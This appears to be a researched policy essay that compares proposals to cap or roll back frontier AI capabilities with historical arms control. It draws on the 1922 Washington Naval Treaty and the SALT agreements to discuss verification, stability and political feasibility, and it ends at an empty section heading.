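# Capping future AI capabilities or rolling back existing ones: lessons from arms control

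## Freezes, ceilings and reductions: what each would mean for AI

Governments and companies that want to limit dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) can either stop AI systems from becoming more capable than an agreed level or remove some existing capability, by withdrawing or deleting models or taking computer chips out of service. Rival states have faced the same choice over their weapons since the early twentieth century and have tried both. Under some treaties they held arsenals at a given size, and under others they scrapped battleships, missiles and stocks of poison gas. Such efforts are generally called arms control. *The Foundations of Arms Control*, a Peace Research Institute Frankfurt course text by Daase and Kuhn, uses the term for any cooperation between potential adversaries that makes war less likely, limits its violence or lowers the cost of preparing for it.

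A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to users. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips adjust the weights automatically until the model does well on its training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and making another copy costs almost nothing. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, and it rises as methods improve.

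A developer can also build a good model more cheaply through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. This copies much of the stronger model's ability without access to its weights. Many leading companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish open-weight models that anyone can download. The best open-weight models lag less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In these debates, the "frontier" means the most capable models in existence at a given time, released or not, and "deployment" means making a model available for use, inside a company or to customers.

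### Two rules compared

Suppose a government bans companies from training any model stronger than today's best. Customers can keep using today's best model and notice no change, because the ban disrupts only plans for stronger models. If the government instead orders companies to withdraw or delete today's best model, customers lose a tool they have built their work around, the developer loses an asset it has paid for, and the strongest remaining model is last year's.

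Which rule does more for safety depends on where the danger comes from. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause agreed between a leading country and a following one, splits the danger in two. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with every gain in capability. Together they give the chance per month of a catastrophe:

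λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the frontier, dF/dt its rate of increase, h the state hazard, k the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S the stock of safety knowledge. A freeze sets dF/dt to zero, which eliminates the step hazard. The state hazard continues each month, and only safety research reduces it. With Gan's numbers, a year of research at the ordinary rate cuts it to about 36 percent of its original level. Withdrawing the strongest models would immediately lower F, and therefore h(F).

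Gan assumes, for the sake of the example, that the two hazards contribute equally over a full-speed period of development. Much of the disagreement between people who would cap AI and people who would roll it back comes from weighting these hazards differently. Someone who finds present models tolerable but fears the next ones has no reason to delete anything. Someone who thinks present models already help attackers will find a freeze too weak, as will someone who worries mainly about recursive self-improvement (the use of AI models to build more capable successors) and thinks present models are already good enough at it to matter.

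### Levels, stocks and flows

A *freeze* holds a quantity or capability at its present level. A *ceiling* sets a maximum, which may be above, at or below that level. *Cap* is the common word for freezes and for ceilings that limit growth without removing anything. A *reduction* removes or destroys part of what already exists, and a *rollback* is a reduction that returns a programme or technology to an earlier, less dangerous state. Deleting an obsolete model, for example, is a reduction but not a rollback, because it shrinks a company's stock of models without making anyone safer.

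Arms control specialists make a similar distinction between arms control and disarmament. Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003) write in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations lexicon, that disarmament measures lower military capabilities, while arms control measures do not necessarily do so. But the distinction is not sharp. Daase and Kuhn point out that arms control can even permit a side to build up at a limited rate if that restores a balance, and that abolishing a weapon is still a numerical limit, set at zero.

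Freezes, ceilings and reductions can each apply to a flow, such as new production, or to a stock, meaning what already exists. The clearest example is a proposed treaty on fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium that go into nuclear weapons, which diplomats have discussed for years but never begun to negotiate. NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)* explains that states that want only to ban new production speak of a fissile material *cut-off* treaty, while those that want to include existing stocks tend to drop the word "cut-off". UNIDIR's *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut off Treaty Process* (2024) treats the same issue as a question of whether this would be a disarmament treaty at all.

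Countries disagree about a ban on producing fissile material for weapons because it would preserve the differences between their stockpiles. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had all stopped production by 1996, so a ban would change little for them. Pakistan still produces the material and has blocked the talks. It fears that a ban covering only new production would lock it into having a smaller stockpile than India, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance*.

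In AI, the flows are new training runs and new chips, and the stocks are model weights, deployments and installed chips. Unlike enriched uranium, which does not help anyone enrich more, AI stocks help produce further capability. Installed chips train new models, and existing models help researchers improve training methods. If a limit covers only one flow, developers may therefore still use existing stocks to increase capability in other ways.

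### What an AI rule could act on

Arms control agreements apply at different stages of a weapon's life. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish treaties that deny states the underlying technology, treaties that ban production and stockpiling, treaties that limit numbers, and rules on use in war. A rule on AI could target at least six different things.

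| Target | As a cap | As a reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP | Only for future runs, by lowering the permitted size; nobody can undo a finished run |
| Measured capability | Forbid new models that score above a set level on agreed tests | Withdraw or delete models that already score above it |
| Research | Forbid particular lines of work | Hardly possible, since published methods stay known |
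| Chips | Limit production, or the number one owner may hold | Take installed chips out of service |
| Weights | Forbid stronger sets of weights, or further copies | Delete them, wherever the copies are |
| Access | Admit no further users or uses | Withdraw a model, or bar some users and uses |

Compute is the easiest of these to count, but it is only an indirect measure of danger. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a ceiling on training compute would not halt progress, even if set below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Capability is more directly related to the danger, but a limit on it would be only as good as the tests used to measure it, and the parties would have to accept the same tests.

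The entries in the table also overlap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a draft treaty that would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. By its estimates, the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about four and five times that much, so the ceiling would be a reduction relative to the training runs of 2025. Yet the draft would allow both models, and all stronger existing ones, to stay in use, so it would limit new training without rolling back existing capabilities.

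Even a simple rule that nobody may train a model more capable than today's best would affect companies differently. It would freeze the leader, but for a company half a year behind it would be a ceiling, and that company could keep improving until it caught up. A rule that froze every company at its own level would instead preserve their current ranking. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so both governments would care which rule was adopted.

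Bans on use also blur these distinctions. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic, an American AI developer, to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, as Muhammad Amir recounts in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Such an order stops deployment but leaves the capability in the weights for as long as the developer keeps them, and switching a model back on takes far less effort than training it again.

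### Three tests: verification, stability, political feasibility

A written limit achieves little unless the parties can check that it is being followed, it leaves them with good reasons to keep it, and enough people with power accept it and continue to accept it.

**Verification burden** means what the parties must check, who checks it and how intrusive the checks are. Arms control relies on satellites, data exchanges and inspections, among other means. None of them gives certainty, as Daase and Kuhn stress, but they can make secret violations harder to carry out. However, an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see weaknesses. Lamberth and Scharre, following the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, count this trade-off among the main reasons why arms control is rare. It would arise in AI too, because someone with enough access to confirm which model a data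 centre is running may also have enough access to steal it.

The hardest part of verification is often the *completeness problem*, which is showing that a declared stock is the whole stock. Inspectors can watch a state cut up a hundred declared missiles and learn nothing about any it did not declare. The problem looks severe for model weights, because a copy needs only storage space, and witnessing a deletion on one server does not reveal whether copies remain on others.

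Caps face the same problem, since checking a limit on training requires knowing where the chips are. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which makes them easier to find. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a data-centre chip, outside monitored facilities; that many cost about $500,000 in 2025. A few firms make most new chips, so these are fairly easy to track. To find chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, power consumption data, whistleblower reports and intelligence work. How well these checks must work depends on who might try to evade them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on evasion.

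An arrangement has **stability** when no party has a strong incentive to cheat, race or strike first. The worry about striking first comes from Cold War theory, which held that if attacking first brings an advantage, each side may attack merely because it expects the other to. Stability depends partly on *breakout time*, the time a violator would need to get from the permitted level to the dangerous one. A long breakout time gives the other parties a chance to notice and respond, which makes cheating less attractive. Breakout time became the working measure of the nuclear deal with Iran.

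Gan's model uses a quantity similar to breakout time, the number of months a following country would need to catch a leader that has stopped. Two countries pause, and each would do best by advancing in secret while the other waits. Monitoring detects secret advances at a rate of *m* findings per month, and a finding is useful only within a window of *w* months, while there is still time to respond. To deter cheating, *m* must be at least ξ/*w*, where ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. But monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement, which puts an upper limit on *m*. In Gan's example, ξ is 0.383 and the upper limit is 0.0556 findings per month, so the agreement can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

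The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, but Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme with more chips catches up sooner, so the window shrinks to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, falling below the critical value in month 18.9. That date is unreliable because the payoffs are invented, but the mechanism is more plausible. If the parties freeze capability but let chips accumulate, the agreement weakens even if nobody breaks it.

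A rollback moves everyone further from the dangerous level of capability, which lengthens breakout time, the time a cheater would need to reach that level. It also makes cheating more rewarding. A hidden copy of a frontier model gives little advantage while every large developer has such a model, but it could be the best model in the world after a general deletion.

**Political feasibility** depends on who loses what and whether support lasts. Tulliu and Schmalberger observe that states usually prefer to limit the arms in which others have the advantage. A freeze suits whoever is ahead. Reductions also require states to agree on how to share the cuts. NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated for about fifteen years over cutting their forces in Central Europe without reaching an agreement, partly because they could not agree on whether to cut proportionally or down to fixed ceilings.

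Two patterns in the history of arms control suggest that AI limits of any kind will be hard to achieve. Lamberth and Scharre judge that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and few governments now see AI that way. Most agreements also came only after states had deployed the weapons. Daase and Kuhn find just one surviving treaty that was reasonably preventive, the ban on placing weapons of mass destruction in space. A cap on AI that nobody has built yet would also be preventive, so it would have little precedent. It would have one political advantage over a rollback, though, because people tend to defend what they already use more fiercely than what they have only been promised.

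Countries can also stop supporting a treaty after they sign it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because the threat from Russia had changed their view of the mines' military value.

### How far the comparison with arms control goes

Researchers disagree about whether any of this history is a fair guide to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. In these works, the case for the comparison is that both technologies have civilian and military uses, could do harm on a global scale, and make great powers fear falling behind. The case against it is that AI is software, moves faster, has uses throughout the economy, and has had no event like Hiroshima to produce agreement about the risk. Governments also control nuclear weapons, while private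 companies drive AI, which McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks gives industry much more say in what counts as safe. Hatz argues that much of the comparison's value does not depend on close similarity. It provides a vocabulary for rivalry and restraint, makes it easier to discuss ambitious proposals, and offers warnings. One such warning is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

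The sharpest objection comes from Amir, who argues that red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels carry over from arms control to AI but the means of enforcing them do not, because inspectors cannot examine a model the way they can examine a cascade of uranium centrifuges. As evidence, he notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei within a year of the American controls on chip exports. That example shows how a country responds to limits imposed by a rival, but it is weaker evidence about limits the country has agreed to and lets others inspect.

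The objection is also stronger for some targets than for others. Chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. Several of the works in Hatz's review propose monitoring them much as inspectors monitor fissile material, though they acknowledge that chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect. Those works find no direct nuclear parallel for the release of trained weights. The precedents are therefore probably a better guide to capping training than to recalling a model that has already spread.

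## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: scrapping battleships and fixing ratios

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships to compete with one another. Congress had authorised a fleet equal to any other. Japan planned eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and Britain was designing ships larger than any of these. Battle cruisers were faster than battleships and usually had thinner armour. Navies called both types capital ships and measured their strength by them. On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three countries stop building capital ships, and he named the ships that each should scrap. The three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy on 6 February 1922.

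### A halt, a set of ceilings and a scrapping list

The treaty, whose text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), combined a freeze, ceilings and a reduction. The signatories could not start any new capital ships for ten years, apart from a few agreed replacements. The treaty capped each country's total capital ship tonnage, with the caps set in a fixed ratio, and limited new ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of every capital ship not on an agreed list. They had six months to make each one unfit for war, partly by removing its guns and ammunition, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target.

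The table's columns for ships and tonnage given up show what Harding and Hughes (1921) proposed at the opening session, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*. The other columns show the treaty's terms.

| Country | New ships given up | Old ships scrapped | Tons given up | Ships kept at first | Ceiling in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 | 18 | 525,000 | 5 |
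| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 | 22 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 | 10 | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | none | none | none | 10 | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | none | none | none | 10 | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships rather than 70, apparently because it left out the four British ships that were only on order. The final list differed slightly from the proposal. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted scrapped, and gave up an older one. To compensate, the United States finished two of its new ships and scrapped two more old ones, while Britain built two and scrapped four. The American and Japanese totals stayed at 30 and 17.

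About 57 percent of the tonnage in the proposal belonged to ships that were unfinished or only planned. For the United States, the share was 73 percent. The ships scrapped from active service were mostly the oldest, so the scrapping was largely a reduction rather than a rollback. The navies kept the strongest ships of 1921 and gave up the next generation. In his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, John Maurer points out that arms control theory usually predicts the reverse, that states will scrap old weapons and protect promising new ones.

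### The argument over Japan's 60 percent

Japan's navy had held since 1907 that it needed 70 percent of American strength, and Hughes offered 60. Both navies expected that in a war the American fleet would cross the Pacific to fight near Japan. Their planners had made similar calculations about such a war, and they thought ten percentage points could decide who won.

The Japanese delegation was divided. Its head, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, thought that Japan could not win a building race against the much richer United States. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he also saw that mutual cuts would make the American fleet less of a threat. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, argued that American wealth meant Japan needed a larger fleet in peacetime, because the United States could turn its industry to war quickly.

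Hughes could follow much of this in the delegation's telegrams. A codebreaking office known as the Black Chamber, run by Herbert Yardley and paid for mainly by the State Department, had broken the Japanese diplomatic code, and it deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*. The most useful was probably a cable from Tokyo that the office intercepted on 28 November. As Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, recounts, it told the delegates to avoid a clash and set out four positions in order:

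1. 70 percent.
2. 65 percent.
3. 60 percent, provided that Japan kept the *Mutsu* and the powers limited their fortifications in the Pacific.
4. Hughes's original 60 percent, which Tokyo wanted to avoid if possible.

By 12 December Japan had accepted 60 percent. In return, the three powers agreed not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones on many of their Pacific islands. The restriction covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong on one side and Formosa and several smaller Japanese island groups on the other. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. The delegates argued until the end of January about which islands counted as part of Japan proper.

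Historians differ on how much the codebreaking mattered. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls the decrypts mixed in quality and sometimes late, but credits them with helping to bring Japan to its minimum position. Markle thinks they mainly confirmed a plan Hughes had already made, and notes that the American ambassador in Tokyo was reporting much the same from ordinary conversations. Markle's view fits the outcome better, since Japan ended almost exactly at its third position and Hughes never got it down to the fourth. The cables may even have misled Hughes. Markle infers from them that the demand for 70 percent came from the delegation rather than from Tokyo, but Sadao Asada, in another chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, shows that a navy committee had declared it an absolute requirement that July.

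The concession on bases was large because, with no strong American or British base nearby, Japan's smaller fleet would dominate the western Pacific in the first stage of any war. An American critic in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) called the quarrel over the ratio "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real gain. But the United States gave up less than this suggests, since Congress was unlikely to pay to fortify bases in the region anyway.

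### What the parties could check

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it started and finished a replacement ship, and give its tonnage and main dimensions. This was enough for counting capital ships. The American battleship *Washington* was 624 feet long and spent 26 months on a slipway in New Jersey before its launch. Few yards could build such a ship, and nobody could build one quickly, so a violator would have given its rivals years of warning. Undeclared ships were therefore hardly a concern. Scrapping was just as visible. For example, the US Navy sank the unfinished *Washington* as a target in 1924.

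Quality was much harder to observe. The treaty measured fleets in tons, and each navy weighed its own ships. It also let navies add as much as 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an old ship, and British officials complained that American refits went beyond the rules. Speed was even easier to conceal. According to a history by the naval codebreaker Laurance Safford, which Markle summarises, the Americans had to break a Japanese naval code to learn that the rebuilt battleship *Nagato* could make 26 knots. They then designed their next battleships to make 27.

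Governments could disagree about whether a ship was finished even when she was in plain sight. Japan claimed that the *Mutsu* was already complete when the conference opened, while American experts judged that she was not. Accounts differ on whether she was commissioned on the opening day or on 1 December.

### Competition moves to other ships

Hughes had also proposed capping the combined tonnage of cruisers and destroyers at 450,000 each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan, with separate limits on submarines. The conference could not agree on these limits. France had accepted a low ratio in battleships but refused limits on anything smaller, and Britain wanted more cruisers than the Americans because it had a worldwide empire to protect. The treaty restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have. Hughes did not propose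 limits on naval aircraft, because commercial aircraft were too easy to adapt for military use.

The navies built large cruisers. Japan and France, which had the lower ratios, also built submarines to compensate. From 1923 Japanese planners assigned large, fast submarines to wear down the American fleet on its way across the Pacific, so that the battleships would meet on more equal terms. The treaty did cap aircraft carriers, but generously, and it let each country convert into carriers two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Half a century after the treaty, the superpowers responded similarly to a freeze on missile launchers, by putting several warheads on each missile.

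Does this displacement mean the treaty failed? The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz, whom Maurer discusses, compared the treaty to price controls, which hold down prices without removing the cause of inflation. Maurer replies that the cruiser race was far cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race would have been. That seems right, at least for the 1920s, since a 10,000-ton cruiser was less than a quarter the size of the battle cruisers Britain had been planning.

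Closing the gap took eight years. A conference at Geneva in 1927 broke up because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. The London treaty of 1930, whose text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies and extended the halt on capital ships through 1936. France and Italy stayed out of the new limits because they could not settle their rivalry.

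By then support in Japan was failing. Any party could end the Washington treaty with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. When another conference opened in London a year later, Time reported that everyone expected it to fail. Japan soon walked out. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and Japan began building the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships ever made.

### Was it the money?

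A common explanation for the treaty is that it saved everyone money, which all three governments wanted to do. Britain owed large war debts to American lenders, and its prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared that a naval race would hold back recovery. Japan was in a recession, and Kato Tomosaburo had told its parliament in 1919 that the country could not afford to compete with the United States. France could not afford to build up to the higher ratio it demanded. Berkowitz even argues that domestic politics would have stopped the battleships without any treaty.

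Maurer's chapter gives good reasons to doubt this. Lloyd George had the same motive in 1919, when he twice tried and failed to reach a naval agreement with the United States. In 1921 most officials expected, at best, a deal that let the Americans finish their programme while the others built to match it. President Harding planned for a refusal, which would have helped him persuade Congress to pay for a bigger fleet. Britain had reluctantly decided to compete if the talks collapsed.

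The timing of the offer also mattered. The United States had spent more than $330 million on its 15 unfinished ships, and Maurer estimates that after another year at least seven of the least complete would have been more than half built. The *Mutsu* shows how hard it was to surrender a ship that was nearly ready. The wish to save money was probably necessary for an agreement, but it led to one only because Hughes made a specific offer before the ships were finished.

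### Did the ratio store up resentment?

The 60 percent limit plainly caused resentment inside the Japanese navy. On the day Japan accepted it, Kato Kanji was heard shouting that "war with America starts now". He soon became vice-chief of the Naval General Staff, and in 1923 Japan adopted a defence policy that named the United States as its main likely enemy and treated war as inevitable. Kato Tomosaburo, the only man with the authority to restrain him, died that August. As commander of the fleet, Kato Kanji then tried to make up for the missing ships with relentless night exercises. In one 1927 exercise, four cruisers collided, with 120 casualties. At Geneva that year, Japanese delegates helped draft a compromise that would have given Japan 68.7 percent of the agreed tonnage in smaller warships, but Tokyo rejected it because it fell short of 70 percent.

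The Japanese navy's anger had other sources besides the ratio. The navy had seen the United States as a potential enemy since 1907. The reductions also ended careers, and the naval academy's intake in 1922 was less than a fifth of the previous year's. Asada notes that three of the young officers involved in the attempted coup of May 1932, in which the prime minister was murdered, came from the classes most affected. Not everyone in the navy was hostile to the treaty, and in 1928 an official committee judged it to be, on the whole, to Japan's advantage.

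Maurer attributes the collapse mainly to the Great Depression and Japan's expansion in China, and a 70 percent ratio probably would not have satisfied Japan's governments of the late 1930s. Still, the ratio weakened the moderates because it gave their opponents a simple grievance and could change only if the countries that benefited from it agreed.

### A fixed ratio in AI

A fixed ratio between AI powers would probably have to apply to chips or training compute, since capability has no unit like the ton. If the ratio between the United States and China were five to three, China might accept it for Kato Tomosaburo's reason, that an open race could leave it with an even smaller share. But it would probably want something in return, such as an end to export controls. The follower could still narrow the capability gap through better algorithms or distillation, which would give the leader its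 own reason to abandon the agreement, and the follower would still resent being officially second.

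## The 1972 missile freeze and the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s

Fifty years after the Washington conference, the United States and the Soviet Union tried a freeze on nuclear missiles. The United States had already stopped adding intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can fly from one country to the other, while the Soviet Union was still building them quickly. The two governments began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the two SALT I agreements, a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement limiting the missiles themselves. A decade later, a mass movement in the United States demanded a much broader freeze.

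### What the Interim Agreement froze

The agreement counted launchers, the underground silos and submarine tubes that hold and fire missiles. Neither country could start building new fixed launchers on land after 1 July 1972, though both could finish those under construction. The text gives no totals for land-based launchers. The Soviet figure in the table is an American estimate from the official commentary in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021).

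| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

A country could exceed its starting level at sea only by dismantling one older launcher for each new one. The agreement therefore shifted launchers from land to sea without reducing the total. It did not cover bombers, of which the United States had far more.

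The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared to help officials defend the agreement, explain that the United States accepted lower numbers than the Soviet Union because it could not have added missiles quickly anyway. Its next submarine was years away. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 within five years, well above the ceiling of 62. The notes present the freeze as a bargain that interrupted Soviet programmes and left American ones alone. Because they were written to defend the agreement, their forecast may be on the high side. They also concede that the Soviet Union perhaps never meant to build more land-based missiles.

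### Counting from orbit

According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the negotiators wanted rules that each side could check without entering the other's territory. The agreement relied on "national technical means of verification", meaning satellites, radars and other equipment that a country operates itself. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide anything from it. Neither had to change its existing building practices. The American delegation stressed in a separate statement that the promise covered the places where submarines were fitted out or berthed.

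Silos suited this method well because they take a long time to dig and cannot be moved. The two sides also agreed not to enlarge existing silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, which made it harder to replace small missiles with much bigger ones. The United States wanted to ban mobile missiles because they would have been far harder to count. The Soviet Union refused, so the United States settled for declaring that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

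Even when a silo was visible, the two sides could disagree about its purpose. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists the construction of new silos after the freeze among the alleged Soviet violations. The Soviet Union replied that the silos housed launch control posts rather than missiles, and American officials eventually accepted this. Satellites had detected the silos, and nobody disputed that they existed.

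Warheads were another matter. A photograph of a closed silo does not reveal whether the missile inside carries one warhead or ten.

### More warheads on the same launchers

In 1968 the United States began testing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let a missile from one launcher send warheads to several targets. The Interim Agreement did not limit MIRVs, and it expressly allowed both sides to modernise their missiles.

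The United States and the Soviet Union had an earlier chance to stop MIRVs. In *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, Kieninger (2016) explains that American officials expected to be able to monitor a ban on flight tests with satellites and radar. A ban on deployment would have required inspecting the missiles, which the Soviet Union would not allow. So the two sides could limit MIRVs only if they agreed before either had tested them enough to rely on them.

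Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pressed for such an agreement in 1969. He wanted both countries to stop where they were, with no more launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. His agency warned that 400 of the largest Soviet missiles might otherwise carry 3,200 warheads. Smith told Nixon's National Security Council that leaving a weapon out of the agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade him to propose the idea to the Soviets, and the first American missiles with MIRVs went on alert in August 1970.

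The two governments exchanged offers that year. The Americans proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with on-site inspections. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment without inspections, and to allow testing. In briefing notes, the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, blamed Soviet negotiators for the failure. Kieninger, drawing on American archives, concludes that Nixon and Kissinger insisted on inspections because they knew Moscow would refuse. His evidence about their motives is strong. But the Soviet offer was hardly better, since it would have let Soviet engineers catch up in testing while American missiles with MIRVs stayed out of service. It is unknown whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's version.

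The effect of MIRVs on the American force is easy to work out from the figures in Norris and Cochran (1997), *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*. In the late 1960s the 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which made up most of the land-based force, had one warhead each. By July 1975, 550 of them were Minuteman IIIs with up to three:

550 × 3 + 450 × 1 = 2,100 warheads in 1,000 silos

According to the Naval Submarine League, 31 of the 41 missile submarines eventually received Poseidon missiles, which could carry ten warheads each. These submarines had 16 launch tubes each, so their 496 launchers could carry up to 4,960 warheads, with no increase in the number of launchers.

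The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974. By Norris and Cochran's count, its strategic warheads, including those on bombers, rose from 2,550 at the end of 1972 to 4,005 at the end of 1976 and 6,700 at the end of 1979. Comparable American figures are less complete. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the missiles allowed under SALT gave the United States about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet Union 3,700. The Pentagon's public count for January 1979 was 9,200 American and 5,000 Soviet warheads. These counts follow different rules, and Haig's Soviet figure looks high beside Norris and Cochran's, but all of them show steep growth under a freeze that both sides were broadly observing.

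Kissinger had told senators in 1972 that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the life of the agreement, and it did. The problem was with land-based missiles, because the Soviet ones were bigger and each could carry more warheads. At full deployment, the three main Soviet types with MIRVs filled 818 silos and could carry as many as 5,840 warheads, nearly three times the number on all American ICBMs.

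Putting several warheads on each missile made a first strike look more rewarding. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If every missile has one warhead, the attacker uses up two missiles to destroy one and ends up worse off. If every missile has ten, a single missile can destroy five silos holding fifty warheads. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis, or to launch as soon as radar indicates an attack. Submarines at sea remained hard to find, so neither country could expect to escape retaliation, but land-based missiles now made a crisis more dangerous even as they helped deter an attack.

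The Americans were testing MIRVs before the talks began, so the freeze alone does not explain them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty removed one of the original reasons for having them, which was to overwhelm Soviet defences. The other reason remained, as Kissinger later called MIRVs "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers" (Arms Control Wonk, 2016). The freeze had fixed those numbers above the American ones, which left adding warheads as the obvious way to compete. A ceiling on training compute for AI would leave a comparable opening for gains in algorithmic efficiency. Those gains would be harder to monitor, because AI researchers can try out new methods indoors, whereas missile engineers had to test in the open sky.

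### Equal numbers and SALT II

The unequal launcher totals were difficult to defend in Washington. Before the signing, Marshall Wright, an official who handled relations with Congress, warned that few Americans would accept the explanation that the Soviet Union had an active building programme and the United States did not. He expected most to ask why the United States had no such programme.

Congress approved the agreement in September 1972, but Senator Henry Jackson attached an amendment urging the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate wanted equality in the numbers that voters could easily compare, even though the United States was well ahead in warheads and bombers. Japan's naval ministers had faced much the same political problem over the 1922 ratio, but the United States,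 unlike Japan, was in several respects stronger than the country with the larger number.

President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a second treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974, and President Jimmy Carter signed SALT II with Brezhnev in June 1979. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, each country could have a total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, with a lower ceiling of 1,320 that applied mainly to missiles with MIRVs. Because warheads were hidden, the negotiators agreed that once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher holding that type would count as having them. This rule overstated some forces, but it tied the limit to flight tests, which each side could observe.

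The ceilings were still generous. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) describes the treaty's constraint on MIRVs as only moderate, and the number of Soviet warheads kept growing in the 1980s. It grew less than American intelligence had predicted, though. Some projections were as high as 14,000 warheads on ICBMs alone by the mid-1980s. Norris and Cochran estimate that the whole Soviet strategic force, including submarines and bombers, had just under 10,000 at the end of 1985.

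The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter asked it to put the treaty aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments still said they would respect the limits as long as the other did, and Reagan continued this policy as president although he had opposed the treaty. In 1985 the US Navy retired a submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, to stay under the ceiling on missiles with MIRVs. Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986. For several years, an unratified cap had influenced what the navy kept in service, which suggests that both sides valued a predictable opponent even when relations were very bad.

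### The call for a complete freeze

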